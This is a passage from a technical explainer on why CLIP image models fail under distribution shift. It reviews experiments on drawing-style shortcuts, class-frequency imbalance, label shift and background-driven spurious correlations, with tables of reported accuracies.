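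The same errors could also arise without the model inferring class from style. Suppose the training data includes drawings of dogs but not of lions. The model learns what drawn dogs look like directly, but has to generalize to drawn lions from photographs of lions and drawings of other classes. It may then mistake a drawn lion for a dog because it recognizes drawn dogs better. This explanation also depends on the difference in classes between styles. The experiments that follow show that the competing classes matter, but they can't fully separate the two explanations.

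### Replacing the competing sketches

If the sketches do harm because they bias the model towards wrong answers, sketches of objects that aren't among the 345 possible answers should be harmless. Kempf and colleagues replaced the DomainNet sketches with sketches from ImageNet-Sketch, using only classes that have no counterpart in DomainNet. The training data still included sketches, but none of the 15 test classes.

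| Training mixture | DomainNet sketches of 330 classes | Sketches of classes outside the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs and some sketches | 19.2% | 27.1% |
| All styles, some sketches | 28.1% | 36.9% |

The replacement raised accuracy by about eight points in both mixtures. The 36.9% is well above the 30.1% of the model trained without sketches, and closes nearly half the gap between that model and the one trained on sketches of the test classes, which reached 44.3%. Partial exposure to a style can therefore help, and there was no benefit in the main experiment largely because of which classes the sketches showed.

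However, the replacement changes more than the overlap with the answers. ImageNet-Sketch is a separate collection of black-and-white drawings. The 550 unmatched ImageNet classes have about 50 sketches each, compared with an average of 220 per class in DomainNet, so the new sketches show more kinds of objects with fewer drawings of each. That variety might help a model learn how drawings represent objects in general.

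Changing the collection could help or hurt performance. Training sketches usually help more when they resemble the test sketches, which came from DomainNet, so the new training sketches should help less. But a model might have learned to associate DomainNet's drawing style with the 330 classes. Removing those drawings would break that association, even if a broader link between sketches and classes was never the problem.

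A graded version of the experiment rules out some of these alternatives. Kempf and colleagues kept all the sketches of classes outside the 330 answer classes and varied the share of those 330 that also had sketches: 100%, 50%, 30%, 25%, 10%, 5%, 1%, a single class and none. Accuracy generally rose as the share fell, with exceptions at 25% and at the single class. The ImageNet-Sketch drawings were present throughout, so their variety or drawing style can't explain why accuracy was higher with fewer competing sketches.

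The shortcut would also produce a gradual rise. Each answer class with sketches adds one wrong answer that the style makes the model more likely to choose. With half of the classes sketched, about 165 wrong answers have this advantage instead of 330, and with none sketched, the style favors none of the 345 answers. The graded experiment doesn't exclude an effect of overall frequency, since removing sketches of dogs also makes dogs rarer relative to lions, but it does link the harm to the classes on the answer list.

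This makes the problem hard to avoid. Users of a zero-shot model choose the answer classes after training, so a developer can't know in advance which sketches will favour wrong answers. The reliable remedy is to include many examples of the missing combinations of class and style. In a separate experiment, Kempf and colleagues gradually added images of the 15 classes in the test style while keeping the dataset the same size. Accuracy rose roughly linearly for every style except doodles, and reached its maximum only when all the available images were included. If accuracy on sketches rose in a straight line from 28.1% to 44.3%, adding a tenth of the sketches would raise it by about 1.6 percentage points.

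The straight line is some evidence that the model didn't learn a strict rule that sketches never show lions, because a handful of counterexamples should overturn such a rule quickly. It fits better with the model slowly learning what each drawn object looks like. For doodles, however, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images, so the earliest examples brought the largest gains.

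### Why doodles fail

Doodles are the most extreme case. A model trained on all the styles, but with doodles of only 330 of the 345 classes, recognized 50.7% of doodles of those classes and only 1.7% of doodles of the other 15. A model trained on doodles of all 345 classes scored 51.5% on the same 15, so they aren't unusually hard to recognize as doodles. The first model had learned to recognize doodles, but almost only of classes it had seen as doodles in training.

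Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions. Half of DomainNet's training captions name the style, and doodles look very different from everything else. A model can lower its loss by placing all doodles close to captions that mention doodles, without bringing a doodled lion near other pictures of lions. The image vectors were consistent with this explanation, with the doodles in a separate region.

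To test this, the researchers trained a model whose DomainNet captions used only neutral words such as "image". The doodles' vectors now lay among those of the other styles, but accuracy did not improve. It was 46.2% on the classes the model had seen as doodles and 0.7% on the others. Style words in the captions had separated the vectors, but they were not the main cause of the failure.

The caption control did not change the class mix. Doodles still covered only 330 classes, and a model can lower its loss by using style to predict class even if no caption mentions the style. The continued failure is therefore compatible with a shortcut from style to class. The drop in accuracy from 4.8% without any doodles in training to 1.7% with doodles of other classes also suggests one. But a shortcut can explain only a few points of the lost accuracy, because the model trained without doodles could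 not have learned that doodles belong to certain classes, and it was also wrong more than 95% of the time.

Kempf and colleagues looked for the rest of the explanation inside the image encoder. Their idea was that the model processes doodles separately from other images. A separate mechanism can work for classes with doodles in the training data, but it can't make use of what the model knows about lions from photographs and paintings. They examined the model trained with neutral captions in two ways:

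- They compared how each layer represents the same classes in different styles, using a standard similarity measure called centred kernel alignment. Doodles were less similar to the other styles than those styles were to one another, and the difference was larger for the 15 unseen classes.
- For each class in each style, they identified the tenth of the neurons in each layer with the most influence on the model's answer, and the strongest connections between them. These *circuits* had a similarity of 0.218 between doodles and other styles on a scale from 0 to 1, against an average of 0.268 for the other styles.

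Infographics, on which all the models also did badly, had the next lowest circuit similarity, at 0.246. But paintings scored slightly lower than sketches (0.266 against 0.273), even though CLIP was better at recognizing unseen classes in paintings. The measurements show that separate processing and poor generalisation occur together for one unusual style. Nobody forced the model to use the same mechanisms across styles and checked whether its accuracy then improved, so the direction of causation is unknown.

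The successful cases provide similar evidence. For models whose base corpus was Conceptual Captions 12M, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks an image vector into a few recognizable features out of thousands. They counted how many of a class's most important features were the same in two styles. Training on more styles raised this overlap by about 7 percentage points for clipart and 3 to 4 for sketches. The overlap, much like accuracy, rose almost equally whether or not the training data included part of the test style.

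### Larger base corpora

ImageNet-Captions consists almost entirely of photographs, which keeps the experiment clean but is unusual for a web corpus. Kempf and colleagues repeated the tests on clipart and sketches with Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M as the base. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Its "photographs only" label is inaccurate for these two corpora, because both already contain some drawings.

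| DomainNet images added | Clipart, 3M base | Sketches, 3M base | Clipart, 12M base | Sketches, 12M base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 32.2 | 31.5 | 39.6 | 48.3 |
| Other styles, test style absent | 31.6 | 35.1 | 46.1 | 51.2 |
| Photographs, test style for 330 classes | 28.4 | 30.5 | 38.5 | 41.7 |
| All styles, test style for 330 classes | 35.5 | 33.6 | 48.7 | 51.7 |

With the 12M corpus and all the other styles present, adding test-style images of some classes helped slightly on both clipart and sketches. Kempf and colleagues attribute this exception to domain contamination. The corpus already contains many sketches and clipart images, many of which presumably show objects outside DomainNet's list, and the replacement experiment showed that sketches of such objects help.

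The exception doesn't hold for the mixtures without other styles. In those mixtures, adding sketches of 330 classes to the 12M corpus reduced accuracy on the remaining 15 classes from 48.3% to 41.7%, a larger drop than with ImageNet-Captions. DomainNet has only about 76,000 sketches, less than 1% of a corpus of roughly 10 million pairs. If the result is more than chance variation between runs, a small set of images with a skewed class mix can outweigh the sketches already in the web data.

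So few images may have had so much influence because of their captions. DomainNet's training captions, such as "a sketch of a dog", are nearly identical to the test prompts, while web captions seldom take this form. The model therefore learns the test task directly from the added pairs, and also learns to associate sketches with 330 of the test's classes. In an ordinary web corpus, where captions are longer and often omit the object's name, the same imbalance between styles would probably have a weaker effect. The experiment shows that such an imbalance can produce the bias at dataset sizes from about half a million to 10 million pairs, but it doesn't measure how large the bias is in a model like OpenAI's.

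Work on other kinds of combination has had mixed results. Peng, Uselis and colleagues, in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, tested whether CLIP matches properties to the right objects in artificial images. Accuracy was highest when all the combinations had occurred in training and fell steadily to its lowest when none had. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* is more encouraging. It found that the frequencies of individual objects predicted CLIP's performance well on real images of object pairs that never occurred together in the pretraining data.

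In the Freiburg experiment, adding sketches didn't help with sketched lions, so the separate frequencies of "lion" and "sketch" would have been a poor guide to performance on them. Two objects may never appear together in a corpus merely because both are rare. But if the corpus has many sketches and many lions but no sketched lions, a model can learn that a sketch is unlikely to show a lion.

### The same bias in ordinary classifiers

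Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same images, replacing the captions with labels from 895 classes, which they made by merging the class lists of ImageNet and DomainNet. The bias was clearer in the classifiers than in CLIP, as the accuracies below (in per cent) show. In both rows, the training data include every style except the test style.

| Model and training data | Clipart | Infographics | Paintings | Doodles | Sketches |
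|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, test style absent | 30.8 | 14.5 | 35.7 | 10.1 | 27.4 |
| Classifier, test style for 330 classes | 25.0 | 12.2 | 28.6 | 0.7 | 22.2 |

Partial exposure reduced accuracy in every style, by between 2 and 9 points. Replacing the DomainNet sketches with sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers raised accuracy on sketches by 7.9 points, from 22.2% to 30.1%, a gain close to CLIP's. The effect does not require captions or the contrastive loss.

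Captions may nonetheless reduce this effect. When the test style was absent from training, the classifier was more accurate than CLIP on every style except sketches. When training included 330 classes in the test style, CLIP was more accurate on all five styles. A classifier's labels don't encode any relation between the 345 classes, while CLIP's text encoder can relate a caption about a lion to other captions about lions and animals. This may keep accuracy on the missing classes from dropping as far below the rest. The two kinds of model also had different training schedules, so the difference between them can't be attributed to language alone.

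### Bias towards seen classes

Researchers studying zero-shot learning knew of a similar bias years before CLIP. In zero-shot learning, a model learns from labelled images of some classes, the *seen* classes, and must recognise *unseen* classes from descriptions or other side information. Early tests let the model choose only among unseen classes. *Generalised* zero-shot learning also includes the seen classes as possible answers, which is more realistic and much harder.

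*An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* (2016) observed that models often give seen classes higher scores than unseen ones, so images of unseen classes end up with seen labels. *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) explains why this is difficult to avoid: the model has no labelled examples of the unseen classes to counteract the bias. The 2016 study proposed a correction called calibrated stacking, which subtracts a constant γ from the score of every seen class:

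predicted class = argmax over c of [ s_c(x) − γ · 1(c is seen) ]

With γ = 0 the scores are unchanged, and with a very large γ the model always predicts an unseen class. *A Review of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning Methods* (2020) interprets γ as the prior likelihood that an image belongs to an unseen class. γ therefore compensates for training data in which that likelihood was zero.

In the Freiburg experiments, the models had seen every class but had not seen 15 of them in one particular style, so the correction would have to depend on the style as well as the class. In the lion example, the model behaved as if sketches were ten times as typical of dogs as of lions. If the scores are logarithms of probabilities, subtracting γ = log 10 = 2.3 from the score for "dog" cancels this factor and restores the 60% for "lion". Applying the same correction to photographs would introduce a new error.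 If a photograph is 60% likely to show a dog and 40% likely to show a lion, the corrected model would give "lion" a probability of 87%.

This kind of correction therefore requires a list of the classes that appear in each style. DomainNet has such a list because people chose and labelled its images. For LAION, the Tübingen team's classifiers can find many of the drawings, but someone would still have to identify the objects in them.

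## Matching class frequencies between web data and ImageNet

Listing the classes in each style of a web corpus would take a lot of labelling, but counting how often each class occurs overall is fairly easy, and several groups have done it. One group, led by Xin Wen of the University of Hong Kong, also trained CLIP on web images sampled to match the class frequencies of ImageNet-Captions. Their results help separate a model's preference for common classes from its use of an accidental feature to guess the class.

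### How uneven the classes are

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) collected 4,029 concepts, mostly names of objects, from 27 test datasets. For each concept, they counted the training pairs in which the caption contains the name and an automatic tagger finds the object in the image. In every corpus they studied, more than two-thirds of the concepts had almost no such pairs relative to the size of the corpus.

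The corpora also largely agree on which concepts are common. Concept frequencies correlated at 0.97 between YFCC and Conceptual Captions 12M, and at 0.63 to 0.76 between LAION-400M and each of the three smaller corpora. This makes overall class frequency a less likely explanation for the differences that Nguyen and colleagues found between web sources, although the study did not measure concept frequencies in RedCaps, Shutterstock or the Wikipedia corpus.

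Wen, Zhao and colleagues, in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, counted only the 1,000 ImageNet classes and searched only the captions. They excluded some misleading contexts, such as captions about trucks for the class "ram". In YFCC's 15 million pairs, 29 classes had fewer than ten matches. A CLIP model trained on that corpus still classified at least half of the test images correctly for 12 of these classes, and averaged 48% accuracy over all 29. It also recognized 48% of the images of the kuvasz, a dog breed with no matches. The model may need few examples of some classes, but the search probably also missed some pairs.

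Counts based on images are similarly uneven. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divided DataComp into 50,000 clusters of similar images. The average cluster had about 12,000 images, but some had more than a million and others fewer than 1,000.

### Frequency and accuracy

Udandarao and colleagues compared their counts with the zero-shot accuracy of CLIP models on 17 classification datasets. Average accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of matching pairs:

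acc(c) ≈ a + b log₁₀ n(c)

Here n(c) is the number of pairs that match concept c, and b is the gain in percentage points when n(c) increases tenfold. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for models with the same type of image encoder, grouped by the number of matching pairs.

| Training corpus | None found | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
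| Conceptual Captions 12M | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| LAION-400M | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |

The 1–10 column and the last column are three tenfold steps apart. For Conceptual Captions 12M, accuracy rises by 31.5 points over these steps, so b is about 10.5. Doubling the number of pairs adds 10.5 × log₁₀ 2 = 3.2 points, and a gain of 21 points takes a hundred times as many pairs. For LAION-400M, b is about 6.2 and doubling adds 1.9 points.

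Accuracy on a class depends on much more than the number of matching image-text pairs. For classes with at most ten matching pairs, average accuracy is 12% after training on Conceptual Captions 3M and 52% after training on LAION-400M. The two averages cover different classes, and the counts miss some pairs, but the 40-point gap suggests that a model trained on a large corpus learns much about a rare class from images of other things.

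The relation is also only a correlation, and rare concepts may be harder to recognize for other reasons. Udandarao and colleagues built a test set, Let It Wag!, from 290 of the rarest concepts in LAION-400M, many of them easily confused bird species and aircraft models. CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Two checks make some other explanations less likely. The log-linear trend remained after the researchers removed the 50 million LAION-200M pairs most similar to test images, and it also appeared in models trained on 30 million synthetic pairs with a different mix of concepts.

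Liang and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they changed the balance of the training data while keeping its size at 106 million samples. With clusters of similar images in their natural proportions, CLIP scored 33.8% on ImageNet and 13.4% on Let It Wag!. Making the large clusters even more dominant lowered these scores to 19.4% and 5.1%, and making the clusters much more equal in size raised them to 39.2% and 20.2%. The balance of the data therefore affects accuracy, although the clusters can differ in style and background as well as in class.

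### Why images of a class vary more in LAION

Two datasets with the same number of lemon images can contain very different images of lemons. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, studied this difference by rebuilding ImageNet from LAION-400M using captions alone. About 21 million captions contained the name of an ImageNet class or a synonym. They then used CLIP's text encoder to compare each caption with the dictionary definition of the class, which removed most captions that used the word in another sense. "Puma", for example, is a synonym for "cougar", but on the web it often means the brand. After applying a similarity threshold of 0.82 and further cleaning, they had 822,000 images from 915 classes, which they called LAIONet.

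ImageNet classifiers were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet's own test images. Every class counted equally in this comparison, so class frequencies in the test can't explain the drop. Weighting each class by its frequency in LAIONet lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, partly because the classifiers did worse on more common objects. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy differed by only 2% between the two datasets, so the LAIONet images do not seem much harder in general. But CLIP may have had an advantage, because its own text encoder helped select those images.

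In almost two-thirds of the classes, LAIONet images were also significantly less similar to one another than ImageNet images were. The classifiers did worst in the classes where this difference was large.

Shirali and Hardt attribute the difference to how people selected the images. ImageNet's creators searched the web and then paid annotators to look at each candidate and decide whether it belonged to the class. LAIONet's selection used only the caption t, so once the caption is known, selection gives no further information about the image x:

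P(x | t, selected) = P(x | t)

Suppose half of the web images captioned "lemon" show a whole fruit and half show slices in a drink. Selection by caption keeps this ratio. If annotators accept 90% of the whole lemons but only 30% of the slices, whole lemons make up 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75% of the dataset. Such selection can also create a spurious correlation. If the whole lemons usually lie on a white background, a white background predicts "lemon" better in the dataset than it did on the web.

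Three tests support this explanation:

- ImageNet-V2 has three versions, with images that on average 73%, 85% or 93% of annotators had assigned to the class. The version with the least agreement had more varied images and was the most similar to LAIONet.
- Some of the original Flickr texts in ImageNet-Captions fit many other classes better than the class of their image, so text alone is unlikely to explain why ImageNet includes those images.
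- Shirali and Hardt searched LAION for the captions closest to those in ImageNet-Captions. The images they found were significantly more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of the classes.

LAION's CLIP filter depends on the image as well as the caption and may have removed unusual pictures of an object, so LAION's images are not selected by caption alone. The contrast between the two methods might therefore be larger in an unfiltered corpus.

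### Separating class frequency from the images

LAIONet and ImageNet-Captions differ in both class frequencies and images. To study these separately, Wen and colleagues trained CLIP models on versions of LAIONet with about 450,000 pairs each, the size of ImageNet-Captions. They made their own copy of LAIONet with a looser threshold of 0.7, which gave 3.26 million images. From this they drew random samples at thresholds of 0.7, 0.75, 0.8 and 0.82, and another sample at 0.7 with the same class frequencies as ImageNet-Captions.

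They measured accuracy on ImageNet and the rank correlation between a class's frequency in training and the model's accuracy on it. A correlation of 1 would mean the more common of any two classes always has the higher accuracy, and 0 would mean frequency and accuracy have no consistent relation.

| Comparison | Held constant | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAIONet at different thresholds | Source and size | Variety within classes, caption match and, to some extent, class frequencies | Lower thresholds give a weaker correlation |
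| LAIONet at 0.7, with natural or matched frequencies | Source, threshold and size | Class frequencies | Natural frequencies give a stronger correlation |
| Matched LAIONet and ImageNet-Captions | Class frequencies and size | Images and captions | Lower accuracy with LAIONet; a weaker correlation if CLIP's text encoder is already trained |

The comparison of natural and matched frequencies is the cleanest, because both samples come from the same pool of web images. It shows that the uneven class frequencies of web data make a model's accuracy depend more on how common each class is. Web images themselves can weaken this dependence, but in the matched comparison they did so only when Wen and colleagues used the frozen text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP. The result therefore doesn't apply to a model trained on 450,000 pairs alone.

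The paper reports these results as plots, with axes from 15% to 40% for accuracy and from 0.3 to 0.6 for the correlation. The plots support conclusions about the direction of the effects more than about their exact size. The correlation also partly reflects the range of class frequencies. If accuracy follows the log-linear relation plus unrelated variation between classes, then

r = bσ_f / √(b²σ_f² + σ_e²)

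where σ_f is the standard deviation of log₁₀ frequency and σ_e that of the unrelated variation. Suppose b is 10 points and σ_e is 20 points. With σ_f = 0.5 the correlation is 0.24, and with σ_f = 1.2 it is 0.51, although ten times as many images would help a class equally in both cases. The formula is for the ordinary correlation, but a rank correlation behaves similarly. Natural web frequencies may therefore raise the correlation without making the model any more sensitive to frequency.

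The experiment also doesn't test for shortcuts based on style, because it matches only the class totals and ImageNet's test images are nearly all photographs. Wen and colleagues call a model robust if its accuracy and predictions depend little on class frequency, which is different from effective robustness on sketches or unusual viewpoints.

### Why CLIP favours common classes less than a classifier does

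In 41 released CLIP models, Wen and colleagues found little relation between how common an ImageNet class was in the training data and how often a model predicted it. Class frequency also correlated less with accuracy than it did in ordinary classifiers, and this correlation weakened further as the training data grew.

This is compatible with the log-linear relation, because Udandarao and colleagues averaged over many concepts of similar frequency, which hides the variation between them. When Wen and colleagues grouped classes in a similar way, the rare ones also did worse on average, but results varied widely within each group. For the largest models, frequency mattered most on specialised test sets, such as birds, flowers and satellite images, all of which Udandarao and colleagues included in their average.

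CLIP is less biased partly because it chooses among fewer classes at a time during training. A classifier trained on ImageNet compares every image with all 1,000 classes, while CLIP compares an image only with the captions in the same batch. A batch of 1,024 pairs from ImageNet-Captions contains about 600 classes, so many common classes are absent when the model learns from an image of a rare class. A rare class also seldom appears as a wrong answer for images of common classes, whereas a classifier lowers the rare class's score at almost every step.

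The effect is easiest to see in an idealised model with unlimited data and captions that contain only the class name. An ordinary classifier then learns the score log P(y | x), which includes the frequency of the class. CLIP's wrong captions come from the same corpus as its right ones, so a class that is nine times as common also appears nine times as often as a wrong answer. The best score for the contrastive loss is, up to a constant,

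s(x, y) = log [ P(y | x) / P(y) ]

which divides out the class frequency. Suppose a corpus has 900 dogs and 100 cats, and an unclear image fits both animals equally well. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 90%, but the ideal CLIP model gives it 50%. Real models fall short of this ideal, especially for rare classes with few examples.

To test the role of the batch, Wen and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers that also chose among only some of the classes at each step. Each list of classes included the right answers for the current batch and any others were drawn at random, with common classes more likely to be picked. The lists had 50, 100, 200, 500 or all 1,000 classes. Shorter lists made the predictions depend less on class frequency, until the bias was similar to that of a CLIP model trained on simple captions such as "a photo of a dog". Lists of about 100 classes worked best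 overall, because medium-sized lists also improved accuracy.

Drawing the additional classes with equal probability worked slightly less well than drawing them by frequency. This fits the calculation above, in which common classes must appear more often as wrong answers to cancel their advantage. Wen and colleagues instead suggest that drawing by frequency may help the model learn better features.

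Fuller captions reduced the bias and made CLIP more accurate. But even with captions that contained only class names or similar templates, CLIP's predictions were much less biased than a classifier's, so the limited choice of classes and the additional text seem to reduce the bias separately.

The direct comparison between CLIP and classifiers is confounded because Wen and colleagues trained the two with different optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters. They cite evidence that the type used for CLIP handles rare classes better. The tests with shorter class lists avoid this problem because they compare classifiers with one another.

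CLIP's advantage also has limits. In a more extreme test, Wen and colleagues cut the rare classes in ImageNet-Captions to one image each, or to none, and CLIP trained from scratch failed on these classes too. It did much better with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which already contained information about them. A classifier given that encoder's class vectors improved little until it was also trained with shortened class lists.

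### When imbalance becomes a shortcut

A model that leans towards "dog" because dogs are common has a bias, but it hasn't necessarily learned a shortcut from an accidental feature. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) treats the simpler problem, called *label shift*, in which P(y) changes between training and test but P(x | y) does not. The method estimates the class frequencies in the test from unlabelled images and reweights the model's predictions:

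P_test(y | x) ∝ P_train(y | x) × P_test(y) / P_train(y)

In the corpus with 900 dogs and 100 cats, suppose 10% of the images of each animal are drawings. A classifier gives "dog" a 90% probability for any unclear image, drawn or photographed. If dogs and cats are equally common in the test set, reweighting lowers this to 50% for both styles.

Now suppose that 10% of the dogs but only 1% of the cats are drawings, so the corpus has 90 drawn dogs and one drawn cat. For an unclear drawing, the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 90 / 91 = 99%. Reweighting lowers this only to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) = 91%, and the ideal CLIP model gives the same result. In the formula from Yang and colleagues, dividing by P(y) removes the factor for class frequency but leaves the factor for the attribute. This division makes CLIP less biased towards common classes, but it does not protect the model from shortcuts.

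Class imbalance creates a shortcut when class proportions differ with some feature of the image, as they did in Kempf and colleagues' experiments with sketches. This breaks the assumption of label shift, because the share of sketches within a class changes between training and test.

Rare classes can also acquire spurious correlations by chance. Suppose half of all dog photographs show grass, and a corpus contains only three images of a certain breed. The chance that all three show grass is 1/8. Grass would then be twice as common with this breed as with dogs in general, and a model could use it as evidence of the breed. With 20 independent features that each appear in half of dog photographs, an average of 2.5 would appear in all three images. With 30 images of the breed, it is extremely unlikely that any of these features would appear in all of them. Uneven class frequencies may therefore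 make shortcuts more likely for rare classes, even when no feature favours any class in the wider population.

### When a hidden attribute decides which classes appear

A change in the mix of classes can also cause failures, even when the images within each class stay the same. In *Class Distribution Shifts in Zero-Shot Learning*, Slavutsky and Benjamini (2023) studied models that decide whether two images show the same class, such as the same person, for classes not seen in training. In their setting, an unknown attribute affects which classes appear. For example, most people in the training data may have dark hair, while most people in the test data are blond.

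Slavutsky and Benjamini's mathematical model has two types of class. Some features separate classes of type 1 well but those of type 2 poorly, others do the reverse, and a third group works moderately well for both. In a simulation, they gave images of the same class a variance of 1 on each feature. The variance between classes was 2 on features suited to their type, 0.1 on features suited to the other type, and 1 on features in the third group.

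One way to judge a feature is to divide the average squared distance between images of different classes by the average for images of the same class. This ratio is 1 plus the average variance between classes. The table shows this ratio for the simulation, where type 1 made up 90% of the classes in training and 10% in the test.

| Feature | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Suited to type 1 | 2.81 | 1.29 |
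| Shared | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Suited to type 2 | 1.29 | 2.81 |

Features suited to type 1 look best in training but separate the test classes poorly. In the simulation, ordinary training relied mainly on these features and gave little weight to the shared ones. The type 1 features contain real information about type 1 classes, so they are not spurious in the usual sense. Balancing the number of images per class would not solve the problem, since there would still be nine times as many type 1 classes.

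Slavutsky and Benjamini's remedy does not require knowing the attribute. At each training step, they draw many small groups of classes, often just pairs, and penalise the model if its performance varies between groups. If 10% of the classes belong to the minority type, about 1% of random pairs contain two minority classes. The simulation uses 68 pairs, which gives a roughly even chance that at least one pair contains two minority classes.

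The method improved results on two image collections. In one, a single family made up 10% of the butterfly species in training and 90% in the test. In the other, the share of blond people rose from 5% in training to 95% in the test. The gains over ordinary training were statistically significant on both collections and came mainly from telling minority classes apart. The experiments used small networks without captions, and each involved an attribute with only two values.

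The same problem could affect CLIP, but these experiments don't show how strongly. Many of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so a web corpus matched to its class frequencies also has a large share of dog classes. A model trained on that sample may learn features that distinguish breeds well but are less useful for tools or buildings. *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) extends the theory of contrastive training to tasks with shifted or new classes, and aims to give performance guarantees that account for the change. Slavutsky and Benjamini's remedy would be harder to apply to web data, because it needs class labels to form the groups, and captions often don't name the class.

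## Backgrounds and objects that appear together

Photographs taken on snow show different animals from photographs taken on grass, so the background can indicate the class, just as a drawing style can. An object can also indicate the class of another object that often appears with it, such as a broom with a bucket. In both cases, class frequencies differ between groups of images within one corpus, and this kind of class distribution shift creates a spurious correlation. Counting the backgrounds in a web corpus is laborious, so most of the evidence comes from the mistakes of trained models.

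### Animals on usual and unusual backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, introduced a test set called CounterAnimal. They collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each ImageNet animal class from iNaturalist, a site where people share photographs of wildlife. They removed poor and mislabelled pictures by hand and labelled the rest by background, such as snow, grass, water or sky.

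They then used a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M to divide the photographs. The model had to pick each animal's name from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. If its accuracy on a class varied by more than 5% between backgrounds, Wang and colleagues kept the photographs on the background with the highest accuracy as the "easy" group and those on the background with the lowest as the "hard" group. This gave 45 classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

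The table gives accuracy in per cent, weighting each class equally. The image encoders are vision transformers (ViT), which divide an image into square patches. B and L stand for the base and large versions, and the number is the patch width in pixels.

| Training data | ViT-B/32, easy | Hard | Drop | ViT-L/14, easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 | 80.9 | 63.3 | 17.6 |
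| LAION-2B | 72.9 | 48.7 | 24.2 | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| OpenAI's pairs | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| DataComp | 76.0 | 53.7 | 22.2 | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| ImageNet labels (large model: ViT-L/16) | 79.8 | 64.4 | 15.5 | 83.7 | 72.7 | 11.1 |

The ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, which was used to divide the photographs, had the largest drop. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the drop was 24.2 points for the ViT-B/32 and 10.6 for the largest encoder. Training the ViT-L/14 on LAION-2B, which has about five times as many pairs as LAION-400M, reduced its drop by less than two points. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger encoders and better filtered data help, while more data alone does little. However, the released models were also trained for different lengths of time, so the comparison does not isolate the effects of encoder size, data filtering or data quantity.

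Wang and colleagues also conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP on these photographs. Comparing raw drops in accuracy exaggerates the difference, because more accurate models usually have smaller drops. An ImageNet ResNet-50 and the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M have almost the same accuracy on the easy group (81.4% and 80.9%), but the ResNet-50 leads by 2.8 points on the hard group. An ImageNet model with similar accuracy to OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on the easy group leads it by 4.7 points on the hard group. Part of each lead comes from testing CLIP with a single prompt, "A photo of" followed by the class name. The leads fell to 0.8 and 1.8 points when Wang and colleagues averaged OpenAI's 80 prompts instead.

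Researchers searched LAION-5B for each animal and counted backgrounds among the 100 best matches to check whether the hard backgrounds are rare in web data. The easy background was more common in 36 of the 44 classes they list. For polar bears, 17 images showed snow and one showed grass.

The Arctic fox is an exception, with 23 images on snow and 26 on grass. The selecting model's accuracy still fell from 67.5% on snow to 26.1% on grass. A likely reason is that the fox's coat is white in winter and brown or grey in summer, so photographs on grass often differ from those on snow in the fox's colour as well as the background.

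### Choosing test images by a model's failures

A test built from one model's mistakes puts similar models at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues examined this by repeating their procedure with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in place of the CLIP model. The table compares the drops, in percentage points, on the two versions of the test.

| Model | Photographs divided by CLIP | Photographs divided by an ImageNet model |
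|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 24.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 17.6 | 17.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ImageNet ConvNeXt-S | 8.3 | 15.0 |

On the new version, the CLIP models look more robust. The ConvNeXt-S and the CLIP model trained on DataComp both scored 88.9% on the new easy group, but on the hard group the CLIP model scored 77.1% and the ConvNeXt-S 73.9%. Wang and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that LAION and ImageNet contain different spurious features.

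The figures support this better for ImageNet models, whose drops nearly doubled when an ImageNet model was used to divide the photographs. The large CLIP models had similar drops on both versions, so the backgrounds that CounterAnimal presents as particularly hard for CLIP were hardly worse for them than backgrounds chosen with an ImageNet model. However, several smaller CLIP models had clearly larger drops on the original version, including OpenAI's ResNet-50 and those with the same encoder as the selecting model, ViT-B/32.

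Selection can also create a gap by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy on an animal is 70% on each of three backgrounds, and each background has 146 photographs, the average size of a CounterAnimal group. The measured accuracies will vary with a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and the best and worst of the three will differ by about 6 points on average. This average gap passes the 5% threshold even though the background has no effect.

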